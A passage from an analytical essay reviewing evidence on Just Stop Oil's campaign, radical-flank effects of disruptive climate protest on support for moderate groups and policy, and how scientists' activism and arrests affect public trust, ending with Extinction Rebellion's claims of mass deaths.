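The courts became much harsher. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder, to five years in prison for planning the M25 blockades, and four others to four years each. These appear to be the longest sentences a British court had given for non-violent protest, and the UN's human rights commissioner criticised them. The Court of Appeal later cut Hallam's to four years. Plummer got two years and Holland 20 months for throwing the soup, and their appeals failed. But a jury acquitted the three Stonehenge defendants in October 2025. Parliament had also created new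 offences in 2023, such as locking on and interfering with key national infrastructure, which apply to protesters for any cause, including more moderate campaigners.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its campaign. Several hundred supporters walked peacefully from parliament to Shell's headquarters on 26 April, according to AFP's *Just Stop Oil activist group holds final march* (2025). The group denied that prison sentences had ended the campaign, but it had reportedly struggled to recruit once protesters were likely to be jailed.

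### Licences and fields

In *Just Stop Oil to hang up the hi vis*, spokeswoman Hannah Hunt says that Just Stop Oil was stopping because its demand had become government policy, making the group "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history".

This was only partly true. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised no new licences to explore for oil and gas but allowed companies to manage existing fields for their lifetimes, as IBTimes UK's *Rosebank Oilfield in Doubt as Miatta Fahnbulleh Faces Labour Revolt* explains. A licence gives a company rights over an area, but the company needs separate consent to produce from a field there. Two large undeveloped fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, already had licences. Officials therefore say the pledge does not cover them, according to The National's *UK approves long-awaited Jackdaw gasfield in North Sea* (2026).

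blooloop's *Just Stop Oil “hang up the high vis”* quotes the group's parting statement, which also claimed that the courts had ruled new licences unlawful. The rulings were narrower. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials who approve a drilling site must take into account the emissions from burning its oil or gas. In January 2025 a Scottish court applied this to the Jackdaw and Rosebank fields and overturned both approvals, though ministers could still approve the fields after a fuller assessment. Greenpeace and another campaign group, Uplift, had brought the Scottish case.

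On 21 October 2026 Fahnbulleh cleared the Jackdaw gas field for production. She said the decision was compatible with Britain's climate commitments and, according to LBC's *Jackdaw gas field approval triggers backlash from environmentalists*, that the government remained "resolute in ending new licences". The next day she had still made no formal decision on Rosebank, though officials told reporters she was minded to reject it.

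In its parting statement, Just Stop Oil also claimed to have kept more than 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground. A licence ban keeps in the ground only the oil that companies would otherwise have extracted. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by The National, Britain's part of the North Sea has already lost 90% of its commercial resources.

The group's contribution to the licence pledge is unclear. Labour adopted the policy in 2023, after more than a year of protests, so they may have had some influence. But the party's leader, Keir Starmer, rejected any association with the group and called it "pathetic" after its Stonehenge protest. Dale Vince, a green energy businessman who had given the group more than £340,000, stopped funding it in October 2023 because he thought the protests helped the Conservatives wage a culture war. Some environmental groups thought Just Stop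 Oil had made it harder for Labour to block new licences.

Research on a similar group, Insulate Britain, gives some idea of how large an effect to expect. The group blocked motorways in 2021 to demand home insulation, and mentions of insulation in the media and Parliament rose significantly afterwards. Commons Social Change Library's *The impacts of climate activism* describes an estimate that the group had a 10% chance of speeding up a package of policies by about a year, which is an average gain of about five weeks. Just Stop Oil could reasonably claim a modest chance of having brought the pledge forward, but not credit for the pledge itself.

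The group has since changed its demand. On 2 September 2026, supporters glued themselves to the road outside parliament during Andy Burnham's first Prime Minister's Questions as Starmer's successor. They called for an end to approvals of all further oil and gas developments and for a fossil fuel treaty, according to News' *Just Stop Oil returns to streets with protest outside UK Parliament* (2026). Police had made 47 arrests by late afternoon. The new demand covers fields with old licences, and Fahnbulleh approved one such field seven weeks later.

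### Before and after the M25 blockades

Researchers at Social Change Lab knew the dates of the M25 blockades in advance, so they could measure opinion first. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November 2022, three days before the blockades began, and 1,415 of the same people again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). The average scores come from Social Change Lab's own report.

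| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

These increases alone are weak evidence that the blockades had an effect. The UN climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November, and without a control group of people who missed the protests, the researchers could not directly separate the summit's effect from that of the protests. They therefore compared individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most over the fortnight also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. Each extra point of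 awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support and 0.14 points more identification. The association with support for climate policies was −0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers attribute the rise in policy support mainly to the summit.

If these estimates are in the same units as the averages, they account for only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, and multiplying that by the estimate of 0.09 gives about 0.02, a third of the 0.06-point rise in support. A third of the 2.6-percentage-point increase in supporters would be just under one person in a hundred. The blockades may also have influenced people whose awareness did not change, since 87% had already heard of the group, but the method could not detect that.

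Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate in general, which could have produced the association without any contrast effect. The researchers reply that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policy, and that awareness of the group was not linked to such support. This is a fair reply, but summit coverage could still have improved the image of a familiar charity without changing anyone's view of petrol cars. The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about the two groups one after the other.

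There were also signs of polarisation. People more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and more if they felt a strong connection. The pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels, but weak in changes over the fortnight.

Social Change Lab had also polled around the April 2022 protests, when Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots, and found no fall in support for climate policies. Only 18% of the public supported the protests themselves, though, according to a comment by one of the researchers on *Protest movements*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

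### Two groups in one experiment

An experiment solves the control-group problem because researchers randomly assign people to read about different protests. For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Participants first read about one activist group, whose tactics and agenda varied, and then about a second group in the same movement, which was always moderate and always described the same way.

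| What the first group did or wanted | Animal rights (1,116 people) | Climate (1,656 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda | Better conditions on factory farms, less meat | Phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years |
| Radical agenda | End all human use of animal products | End all fossil fuel use within a year |
| Moderate tactics | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Peaceful marches and teach-ins |
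| Radical tactics | Blocked traffic and offices, doused delivery trucks in animal blood, sometimes advocated violence | Damaged company property, threw stones and bottles at employees' cars |

Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the second, moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderates was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first group was radical, compared with 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the climate experiment, it was 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of support to roughly the 56th. People also identified more with the climate moderates and were more willing to sign their petition or go to their events.

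In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain in support.

The results fit a contrast effect. The moderate group's methods seemed milder next to stone-throwing, and people identified with the group more. Those who identified with it more also supported it more. Simpson and colleagues measured these steps but did not vary them separately, so their order is less certain than the overall effect. In one analysis they also found a hint of guilt by association, but other influences outweighed it.

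A radical agenda did much less for the moderates, although it badly hurt the group that held it. In the climate experiment, it had no significant effect on any attitude to the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, it raised identification with the moderates but not support for them. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, because actions have happened, while activists write mission statements to look good. That is plausible, since a demand to abolish fossil fuels within a year may look like posturing in a way that breaking a windscreen does not.

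But the experiment manipulated tactics more strongly than agenda. In the climate version, radical tactics raised ratings of how radical the first group's methods were by 46 points out of 100, while the radical agenda raised ratings of how radical its aims were by only 26. If each of those points had the same effect for agenda as for tactics, the radical agenda should have raised support for the moderates by about 2 points. The actual difference was 0.5, with a margin of error of nearly 3 either way. The experiments therefore show that radical tactics can produce a contrast effect, but they give weaker evidence that a radical agenda cannot.

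Radical tactics did not lower support for climate policies or willingness to eat less meat. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. The researchers note that their design favoured a contrast effect, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. In real life, people might hear about a blockade and then about a petition weeks later, when they remember only that they found climate activists a nuisance.

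Dasch and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect with more violent groups. In a British experiment with 485 people, one student group campaigned peacefully for greener catering while another harassed people and injured a security guard. The peaceful group received more support than in a version where both groups were peaceful. In an American experiment on fracking, with 455 people, the radicals received less support than in a version where everyone was violent, but the moderates did not clearly gain.

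### The activist's dilemma

Two years earlier, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had published much more discouraging findings on the activist's dilemma. They ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, supported the movement less than people who read about milder ones. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. Support was lower because people thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

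These findings are compatible with the later experiments on radical flanks, which Feinberg and Willer also worked on. In both sets of studies, the people who used extreme tactics became less popular. A movement with several organisations might still escape the dilemma if its moderate groups gain support by contrast with its radical ones, an option that a single organisation does not have.

The French preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, casts doubt on this hope. It reports an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. A control group provided the baseline, and the other participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate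 movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger falls, and the extreme actions did not benefit moderate climate activists.

A lack of participants is unlikely to explain the absence of a gain. If the researchers divided people about equally, each of the five groups had around 1,600. With groups of that size, the study would very likely have detected a gain as large as the American one, which was 0.14 standard deviations.

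### What newer studies add

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and his colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. In both experiments, people thought the activists who blockaded the building were more immoral than those at the rally, and supported them less. But the British participants, whom the researchers questioned in more detail, also became more worried about climate change and more inclined to do something about it. It made no difference whether the activists targeted an oil company's headquarters or a shopping centre.

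Nylund says his team found no evidence that extreme protests reduce support for the wider movement. But with about 255 British participants per tactic, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large fall in support, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the French study, which had many more participants and could have detected a much smaller fall.

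*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults who were not activists, suggests that moderates can influence whether a radical flank helps them. The flank raised support for a moderate group only if the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it, not if they endorsed it. When the moderates distanced themselves, people saw them as less radical and identified with them more. (The founders of the Öko-Institut had similarly kept their distance from the West German radicals in 1977.) The moderates in the American experiments neither condemned nor praised the stone-throwers and still gained, so distancing is probably not always necessary, but endorsing the radicals seems to remove the benefit.

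Most of these experiments used neutral descriptions, but newspapers rarely describe people who block roads neutrally. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises an analysis of German news coverage, which found that reports on the Last Generation, a group known for road blockades, mainly concerned extremism and criminality. Reports on the Fridays for Future school strikes covered the protesters' demands more. The coverage alone doesn't show how much of the hostility came from the press and how much from the blockades.

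Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, varied the tone of a report separately from the tactic it described, and measured donations instead of stated opinions. Their 1,907 British participants could earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They then read a neutral or negative report about moderate or radical activists and decided whether to give some of the money to a climate charity. Participants who read negative reports donated slightly less, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among those who read neutral reports, people who read about radical tactics judged them less acceptable and less effective, and these judgements were associated with lower donations. This last analysis was exploratory, so its result still needs to be tested in a new experiment. The study was too small to reliably detect effects on donations below about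 four percentage points.

The most realistic experiment, reported in Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used real news articles. Her team collected every mainstream British news article on a disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. Many were about Just Stop Oil. The preliminary results compare 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

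| Outcome | Without an article | Effect of reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
| Supports three climate and environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 |
| Agrees "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 |

The effects are presumably in percentage points, since a 13% rise on a base of 13% would be too small to detect. Reading an article therefore doubled the share of people who named the environment as a top problem, although people who had just read about an environmental protest would almost certainly have the environment in mind. Unlike in Nylund's experiment, reading an article made no measurable difference to concern about climate change or plans to act.

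Vandeweerdt leans towards calling the protests beneficial, because policy support matters more to her than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of the twelve colleagues she asked, six agreed, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to say. The policy result is also less certain than the result on environmentalist identity. A simple comparison of percentages in groups of this size would have a margin of error of about four points, more than the reported gain. The result must therefore depend on a finer scale or a statistical adjustment, and it would be wise to wait for the full paper.

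### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies by sample, tactics, baseline and outcome. It leaves out the donation experiment, which included no questions about any moderate group or policy.

| Study | People | Most radical tactic | Compared with | Moderate groups | Policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 Americans | Property damage, stones thrown at cars | A peaceful second group | Gained | No fall |
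| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 Britons | Motorway blockade | Same people beforehand | Gained | Rose, with no link to awareness of the group |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French | Damage to infrastructure | Control condition | No gain | Fell |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 Austrians | Radical acts such as vandalism | No radical flank | Gained if they distanced themselves | Main result concerns moderates |
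| Nylund, in Anthropocene | 511 Britons | Blockade and spray paint | A peaceful rally | Main result concerns the activists | No fall, concern rose |
| Vandeweerdt | 3,222 Britons | Whatever the news reported | No article | Main result concerns the public's views | Rose slightly |

The severity of the tactics does not explain the disagreement. The American participants read about stones thrown at employees' cars, which is at least as severe as anything on the French list, but the moderates gained support and support for the policy did not fall. Severity does predict how much support the radicals lose, and within the French study it also predicts the damage to the cause. Chamberlain and Madsen conclude in their 2025 review of research on radical flanks that harm to moderates is more likely when violence is involved. That may be right on average, but the British catering experiment is a clear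 exception.

The difference in baselines is a better explanation. Simpson and colleagues compared a moderate group beside a violent one with the same moderate group beside a peaceful one, but never tested the moderates alone. If a second peaceful group competes with the first for sympathy, moderates could do better beside a violent group than beside a peaceful one, but no better than they would alone. The French result would then be consistent with the American one. This is a guess, and the Austrian experiment is some evidence against it, because moderates there gained from the presence of a radical flank if they disowned it.

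Reactions to climate protest also differ between countries. Hendrik Meyer, who led the German media study, suggests that blocking cars may offend Germans as deeply as violence offends people elsewhere. France had a revolt over fuel taxes in 2018, which might make French people quick to associate climate protest with higher costs for themselves. None of these experiments ran in several countries at once, so these explanations remain untested.

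The most consistent finding is that people who block roads or break things get less support than peaceful protesters, which held every time researchers measured it. Radical tactics slightly increase support for moderates, but moderates who endorse the radicals probably lose that gain. The effect on support for climate policy is also small, and it is unclear whether it is positive or negative. The French study is the strongest evidence of harm because it is the largest and used a representative sample. The British results point the other way, but the most realistic British experiment is preliminary and the M25 survey had no control group.

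Almost all of these studies also measured opinion within minutes after people read a short text. Just Stop Oil was in the news for three years, and no experiment shows whether the small effects of one article add up or wear off.

### What expert backing has to do with it

These studies provide much less evidence on whether radical tactics hurt a movement more when it invokes experts. The climate movement has expert backing, but it is also very large, has well-known moderate groups, and campaigns on an issue that most people had heard about for decades. Nylund thinks support for climate action may survive disruptive protests because the public already regards the problem as urgent. If researchers find an effect only for climate, any of these features could explain it, and a study of one movement cannot isolate the role of experts.

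The results above do not measure trust in climate scientists either. They do put a limit on one effect of lost credibility, the loss of support for moderate groups. The 2.6-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth is a net figure, so it already subtracts anyone who stopped supporting the group because they had lost faith in the experts. Any such losses in the fortnight of the M25 blockades were therefore smaller than the gains from other causes. The rise is close to the 3 in 100 that moderates gained by contrast in the invented example at the start, but that figure did not subtract such losses. The survey could not detect whether people became more suspicious of scientists without changing their minds about Friends of the Earth.

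The two American experiments offer the nearest thing to a comparison. The moderate climate group invoked experts directly, since its work included teaching the public about the scientific consensus. The moderate animal rights group campaigned against cruelty, which is mainly a moral argument. If radical tactics did extra damage to groups that rely on experts, the climate moderates should have gained less, but both groups gained about 0.14 standard deviations. This counts slightly against the claim that radical tactics do more harm to movements that invoke consensus. However, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.15, as large as the gain itself. The experiments also used different groups, tactics and rating scales, and were not designed to be compared in this way.

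Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could invent a movement about an unfamiliar risk, and tell half the participants that nearly all experts accept its central claim and the other half that most experts reject it. Half of each group would then read about a blockade and half about a march, and everyone would rate a moderate group, the policy and the experts. To detect whether expert backing eliminates a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for the moderate group, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in all, which is fewer than the French experiment recruited. If expert backing only halved the gain, detecting the difference would take four times as many people, or about 25,600.

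## Scientists who join climate protests

Drivers angered by a climate roadblock can still believe climate scientists, but that is harder when the protesters are scientists themselves. If radical tactics reduce public trust in experts, the effect should be easiest to find in protests that scientists join. Several research teams have looked for it by asking people directly whom they trust.

### Lab coats in London

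Scientist Rebellion is an international group of scientists who practise civil disobedience. It held protests in several countries in April 2022, days after the IPCC published a report on cutting emissions. Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA, chained himself to the door of a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles. On 7 April, members put fake oil on Shell's London headquarters and pasted scientific papers to it, and police arrested one scientist.

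Six days later a second group, Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, targeted the British government's business department. The group has about 400 natural and social scientists who support Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience movement. Finnerty (2026), who belonged to the group and filmed the action, describes it in *Scientists as activists*. While other activists created a distraction at the entrance, scientists in lab coats ran across the road, pasted papers to the windows and glued their hands beside them. Police arrested eight or nine of them (Finnerty gives both figures).

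The scientists had thought about their credibility beforehand. They debated how to make the slogan on their coats both accurate and striking, and settled on "New Oil and Gas = Death". One admired Scientist Rebellion's paint-throwing but thought it might not fit the image of a scientist.

According to Finnerty, the action got more press coverage than larger blockades that Extinction Rebellion was holding at Shell at the same time. But newspapers do not always mention that the protesters are scientists. When the group joined a march in 2023, the Daily Mail printed a photograph of them and called them "activists in lab coats". A report like that can hardly change the reputation of scientists, because readers don't learn that any took part.

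### A duty to warn, or a loss of impartiality

Later in 2022, Capstick, Thierry and colleagues published the best-known defence of these tactics, *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*. They argue that scientists can do what other protesters cannot, because the public trusts them and because risking arrest shows that they believe their own warnings. They consider law-breaking justified if it is peaceful, has a chance of working and comes after other methods have failed. All six authors declared that they had taken part in groups that use civil disobedience.

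Their evidence that the tactic works includes an analysis of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world, in which civil disobedience improved the chances of success. This supports civil disobedience in general but doesn't show what scientists add to it. They also reply that studies have found no harm to scientists' credibility from advocacy. That was true, but those studies had tested the effect of speaking up for a policy, not of civil disobedience such as gluing oneself to a ministry.

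They also argue that scientists were never neutral, because politely handing evidence to people in power suits the status quo. In *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024) argue similarly against Ulf Büntgen, a researcher who wants climate science kept separate from activism. Even if scientists were never neutral, the public might trust them less for no longer seeming so.

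Scientists are divided over advocacy. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 American and British climate experts, conducted in 2018, before the London actions. Some feared that advocacy would bias research or make it look biased. One said that an advocate has "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Others thought that scientists abuse their authority when they campaign on matters outside their expertise. In favour of advocacy, interviewees said that they had to defend science when people misused it, and that experts who see a danger have a duty to warn people. Many of those who feared losing credibility worried mainly about losing it among colleagues, whose trust they needed for their careers. The participants in all the experiments below were members of the public, so the results cannot show whether this fear is justified.

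The scientists Finnerty observed felt the duty to warn more strongly, as one would expect of people who had already joined the protests. One, glued to a window, spoke of a duty to the science and to nephews and nieces. Another said that research, papers and meetings with policymakers had not been enough. They also had doubts. One told Finnerty that activists want the most hard-hitting fact or the best slogan, which scientists are reluctant to supply. Finnerty, a social scientist, once stood in a lab coat holding a placard about ancient woodland while a live-streamer waited for him to explain it. He had to say that colleagues had prepared the figure. *Between two worlds* (2024), an earlier interview study by Finnerty, Piazza and Levine, found that some scientists resolved the conflict by arguing that their activism was itself objective and rational.

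*Actions speak louder than words* (Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry, 2024) cites a survey of scientists in which 29% of respondents had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined legal protests and 10% had engaged in civil disobedience. Scientists who care about activism were probably more likely to respond, so the shares among all scientists may be lower.

### Advocacy within the law

Researchers first studied behaviour much milder than protest. *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) used a national experiment in the United States to test reactions to statements by a fictional climate scientist. Advocacy did not consistently lower his credibility, and it had no effect on trust in climate scientists as a group. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, so people seem to have objected more to that policy than to advocacy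 itself.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent Dutch experiment, in which 996 people read a text by a fictional professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which he said what he believed as a scientist, urged everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned removing his own. Readers rated the advocate as slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more caring. People who worried about climate change rated him slightly higher than the neutral professor, while people who did not worry rated him slightly lower. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so this split might well be larger on a subject that divides the public.

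The March for Science, a set of lawful rallies in April 2017, may have polarised Americans' attitudes towards scientists. Matthew Motta analysed surveys of the American public from just before and after the march. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative, while attitudes towards scientific research did not polarise. This is the only evidence here from a real event, so it reflects whatever partisan coverage people saw. As with the M25 survey, other news could also have moved opinion. If the march caused these changes, scientists can lose some of the public's trust without breaking any law, and an average across the whole public could hide the loss.

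### Dr Fraser at the blockade

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested civil disobedience as well as marching. Theirs was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted the design before they collected any data. In October 2024, 2,856 American adults read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The researchers varied two things at random:

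- **The tactic.** The protest was either a legal march or a blockade at which police made arrests.
- **The scientist's role.** In one version only ordinary citizens protested. In another a fictional environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest but stayed away. In the third he joined it.

Participants then said how much they trusted environmental scientists in general, and Dr Fraser if he had appeared, as sources of information about climate change. They also gave their views on the activists and on drilling, and said how much of a $100 prize they would donate to a climate charity if they won it.

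The table gives Bayes factors, which are ratios of how likely the results were with and without a given effect. "25 against" means the results were about 25 times as likely if there was no effect, and "2 for" means they were twice as likely if there was one. Ratios below about 3 are weak evidence either way. The "Role × tactic" column shows whether the scientist's role mattered more with one tactic than with the other, and the "Role × party" column shows whether it mattered more to supporters of one party.

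| Outcome | Scientist's role | March or blockade | Role × tactic | Role × party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in environmental scientists | 25 against | 4.5 against | 10 against | 33 against |
| Trust in Dr Fraser | 1.3 for | 2.3 against | 4 against | 8 against |
| Support for the activists | 1.4 against | Overwhelmingly for | 2 for | 33 against |
| Support for more drilling | 25 against | 2.7 against | 3 against | 17 against |

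People trusted environmental scientists about equally whether Dr Fraser joined the protest, endorsed it or did not appear. This is the firmest result on trust, and the main planned analysis supported it even more strongly, at 38 to 1. The results on trust in Dr Fraser himself are close to uninformative, because the planned analysis slightly favoured no difference and the analysis in the table slightly favoured a difference. If there was a difference, people probably trusted him more when he joined.

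Whichever version of the article participants read, Republicans trusted scientists least and Democrats most, but Dr Fraser's involvement did not widen the gap. This seems inconsistent with the effect of the 2017 March for Science, which appears to have widened it. One possible reason is that the participants read a short, even-toned article, while Americans in 2017 heard about the march from politicians and partisan media.

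The scientist's involvement did not help the protest much either. It did not reduce support for drilling or increase donations, and there was no good evidence that it made the activists more popular. This counts against the claim by Capstick and colleagues that scientists lend special weight to civil disobedience, but may not count against their claim about urgency, which the experiment did not measure. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist R. S. Friedman, students who read about a scientist arrested at a protest saw a climate-related problem as riskier, and did not find the scientist significantly less credible.

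The comparison of roles and tactics is the closest so far to the experiment proposed at the end of the last section, which would combine expert backing with disruption. A scientist's presence did no more damage to trust in environmental scientists at a blockade than at a march. But every version of the article, including the one with only citizens, had a paragraph on what scientists say about limiting warming, so the experiment varied whether a scientist took part but not whether experts agreed with the protesters. Many readers may also have paid little attention to Dr Fraser. When asked to describe the coverage in a sentence or two, only 29% of the people who had read about him mentioned a scientist taking part in or endorsing the protest.

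### A scientist who stays out of it

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) point out that this design had no non-activist scientist for comparison, because Dr Fraser always took the protesters' side. If endorsing a protest already lowers a scientist's credibility, joining it may lower it little further, and comparing the two would miss the initial loss.

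This criticism is right about Dr Fraser. It is weaker for trust in environmental scientists in general, because Dablander and colleagues also measured that trust among people who had read only about citizens protesting. Still, everyone in their experiment read about some protest, so they could show that a blockade probably did no more harm to trust in scientists than a march, but not whether both did some harm.

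In two experiments, Thürmer and colleagues asked every participant to read about two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not, and to rate both.

In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with the two scientists' comments about equally.

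The second experiment, in September 2025, sampled 636 Americans who matched the population by age, gender and politics. This time police had recently arrested the activist scientist for trying to block trains carrying gas or plastic goods into a port. The other scientist did research, taught and organised lectures.

| Rating | Scientist who stayed out of activism | Arrested scientist | Difference in standard deviations |
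|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | 0.23 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |

These losses are clear, but the ratings started high, and the arrested scientist still scored well above the middle of every scale. The loss of perceived expertise would move a scientist from the middle of the group to about the 26th percentile. The loss of trust in the field would move a person from the middle to about the 40th percentile, and it also reduces the credibility of other experts who did nothing to cause it.

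The design probably exaggerates both losses. The non-activist's profile included praise for answering questions openly and giving "evidence-based information", while the activist's had no similar praise and included a call for "drastic action". Some of the difference may therefore reflect the praise and not the arrest. Participants also read the two profiles one after the other, which invites a comparison that newspaper readers rarely make.

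In the first experiment, a scientist who attended rallies was rated 0.15 standard deviations lower in competence or expertise than the comparison scientist. In the second, a scientist who was arrested was rated 0.63 lower. The larger gap may not be due to arrest alone, because the comparison scientist was also in the public eye in the first experiment but mostly stayed in the university in the second. Dablander and colleagues, who varied the tactic and kept the rest of the article nearly the same, found weak evidence that a blockade damaged Dr Fraser's standing no more than a march did.

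The two teams' results on individual scientists are consistent if most of the loss comes from taking sides at all. Their results on scientists as a group conflict more. One team found no change in trust in environmental scientists, and the other found a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in trust in the activist's field. This may be partly because readers paid more attention to the arrested scientist, who was the subject of the whole text, than to Dr Fraser, who was a detail in an article about a protest. The teams also asked about different groups, and people may more easily become suspicious of researchers who study the effects of plastic goods than of environmental scientists in general.

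### How large a cost, and for whom

On average, scientists lose almost no credibility through lawful advocacy, and they may gain a little when the subject is harmless. They can lose credibility when they call for an unpopular policy, as the nuclear example shows. Scientists who join rallies lose a little perceived competence, about 0.15 standard deviations. For civil disobedience that ends in arrest, the figures from Thürmer and colleagues are reasonable upper limits, with a loss of about half to two thirds of a standard deviation for the scientist and a quarter for the field. The lower limit is zero, which Dablander and colleagues found for scientists in general.

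The field also loses trust only among people who read about the scientist. If a tenth of the public read a profile of the scientist and nobody else's trust changed, average trust in the field would fall by about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts or whether it grows when people see many such stories.

In the second experiment, reading about the arrested scientist lowered trust in the field mainly among participants who did not call themselves activists. Their trust was 5.32 after the profile of the non-activist scientist and 4.76 after that of the arrested one. Participants who called themselves activists, for any cause, trusted the field almost equally after either profile (5.93 and 5.84). The drop was also larger among people further to the right and among those who trusted science less to begin with. If this holds outside the experiment, arrests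 of scientists would drive away few committed supporters but make it harder to persuade new ones.

It is less clear whether this loss of trust changes what people want done. Reading about the arrested scientist made people slightly less willing to save energy or buy greener products. But in the larger experiment, a scientist's participation in a protest did not change support for offshore drilling, which fits the evidence that beliefs about experts have little effect on support for policy.

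All the experiments on protest took place in the United States, where trust in climate science depends heavily on political party. Dablander and colleagues also caution that the public judges different kinds of scientist differently, so the results are weak guidance on other groups, such as AI researchers who protest or resign.

None of these studies tested how people respond to scientists who use violence, make threats or damage property. The most radical act in any of them was an attempt to block a train. The defence by Capstick and colleagues rests partly on scientists accepting personal risk for the good of others, and that part would not cover someone who put other people at risk.

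## Extinction Rebellion's claims about mass death

Even without breaking the law, a movement can lose credibility by claiming that experts found something they did not, and the experts may then correct it in public. This happened in 2019 to Extinction Rebellion (XR), whose first demand was that the British government "tell the truth" about climate change.

XR launched outside Parliament on 31 October 2018. It demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025 and that citizens' assemblies decide how. In April 2019 supporters occupied bridges and junctions in central London, and police arrested more than 1,000 of them. Parliament then declared a climate emergency, and the government legislated for net zero by 2050. In *Extinction Rebellion* (2020), Read and Alexander credit the protests with both.

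Some of XR's claims were sound. When ministers said that Britain had cut its emissions by about 40% since 1990, Rupert Read, a philosopher and XR strategist, objected that the figure left out flights, shipping and the manufacture of imported goods. Anyone could check that these were missing.

### Six billion deaths

Roger Hallam, who co-founded XR and later Just Stop Oil, made a much bolder claim in an interview with BBC World News (2019) that August. He warned of the "slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century" and said that science predicted it. He also expected mass starvation within ten years.

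Six billion deaths by 2100 would average about 75 million a year, more than the annual number of deaths from all causes when the claim was made. A common estimate is that climate change will contribute to about 250,000 deaths a year in the coming decades. That is one three-hundredth of 75 million, although the estimate covers only a few causes of death, such as heat and malaria.

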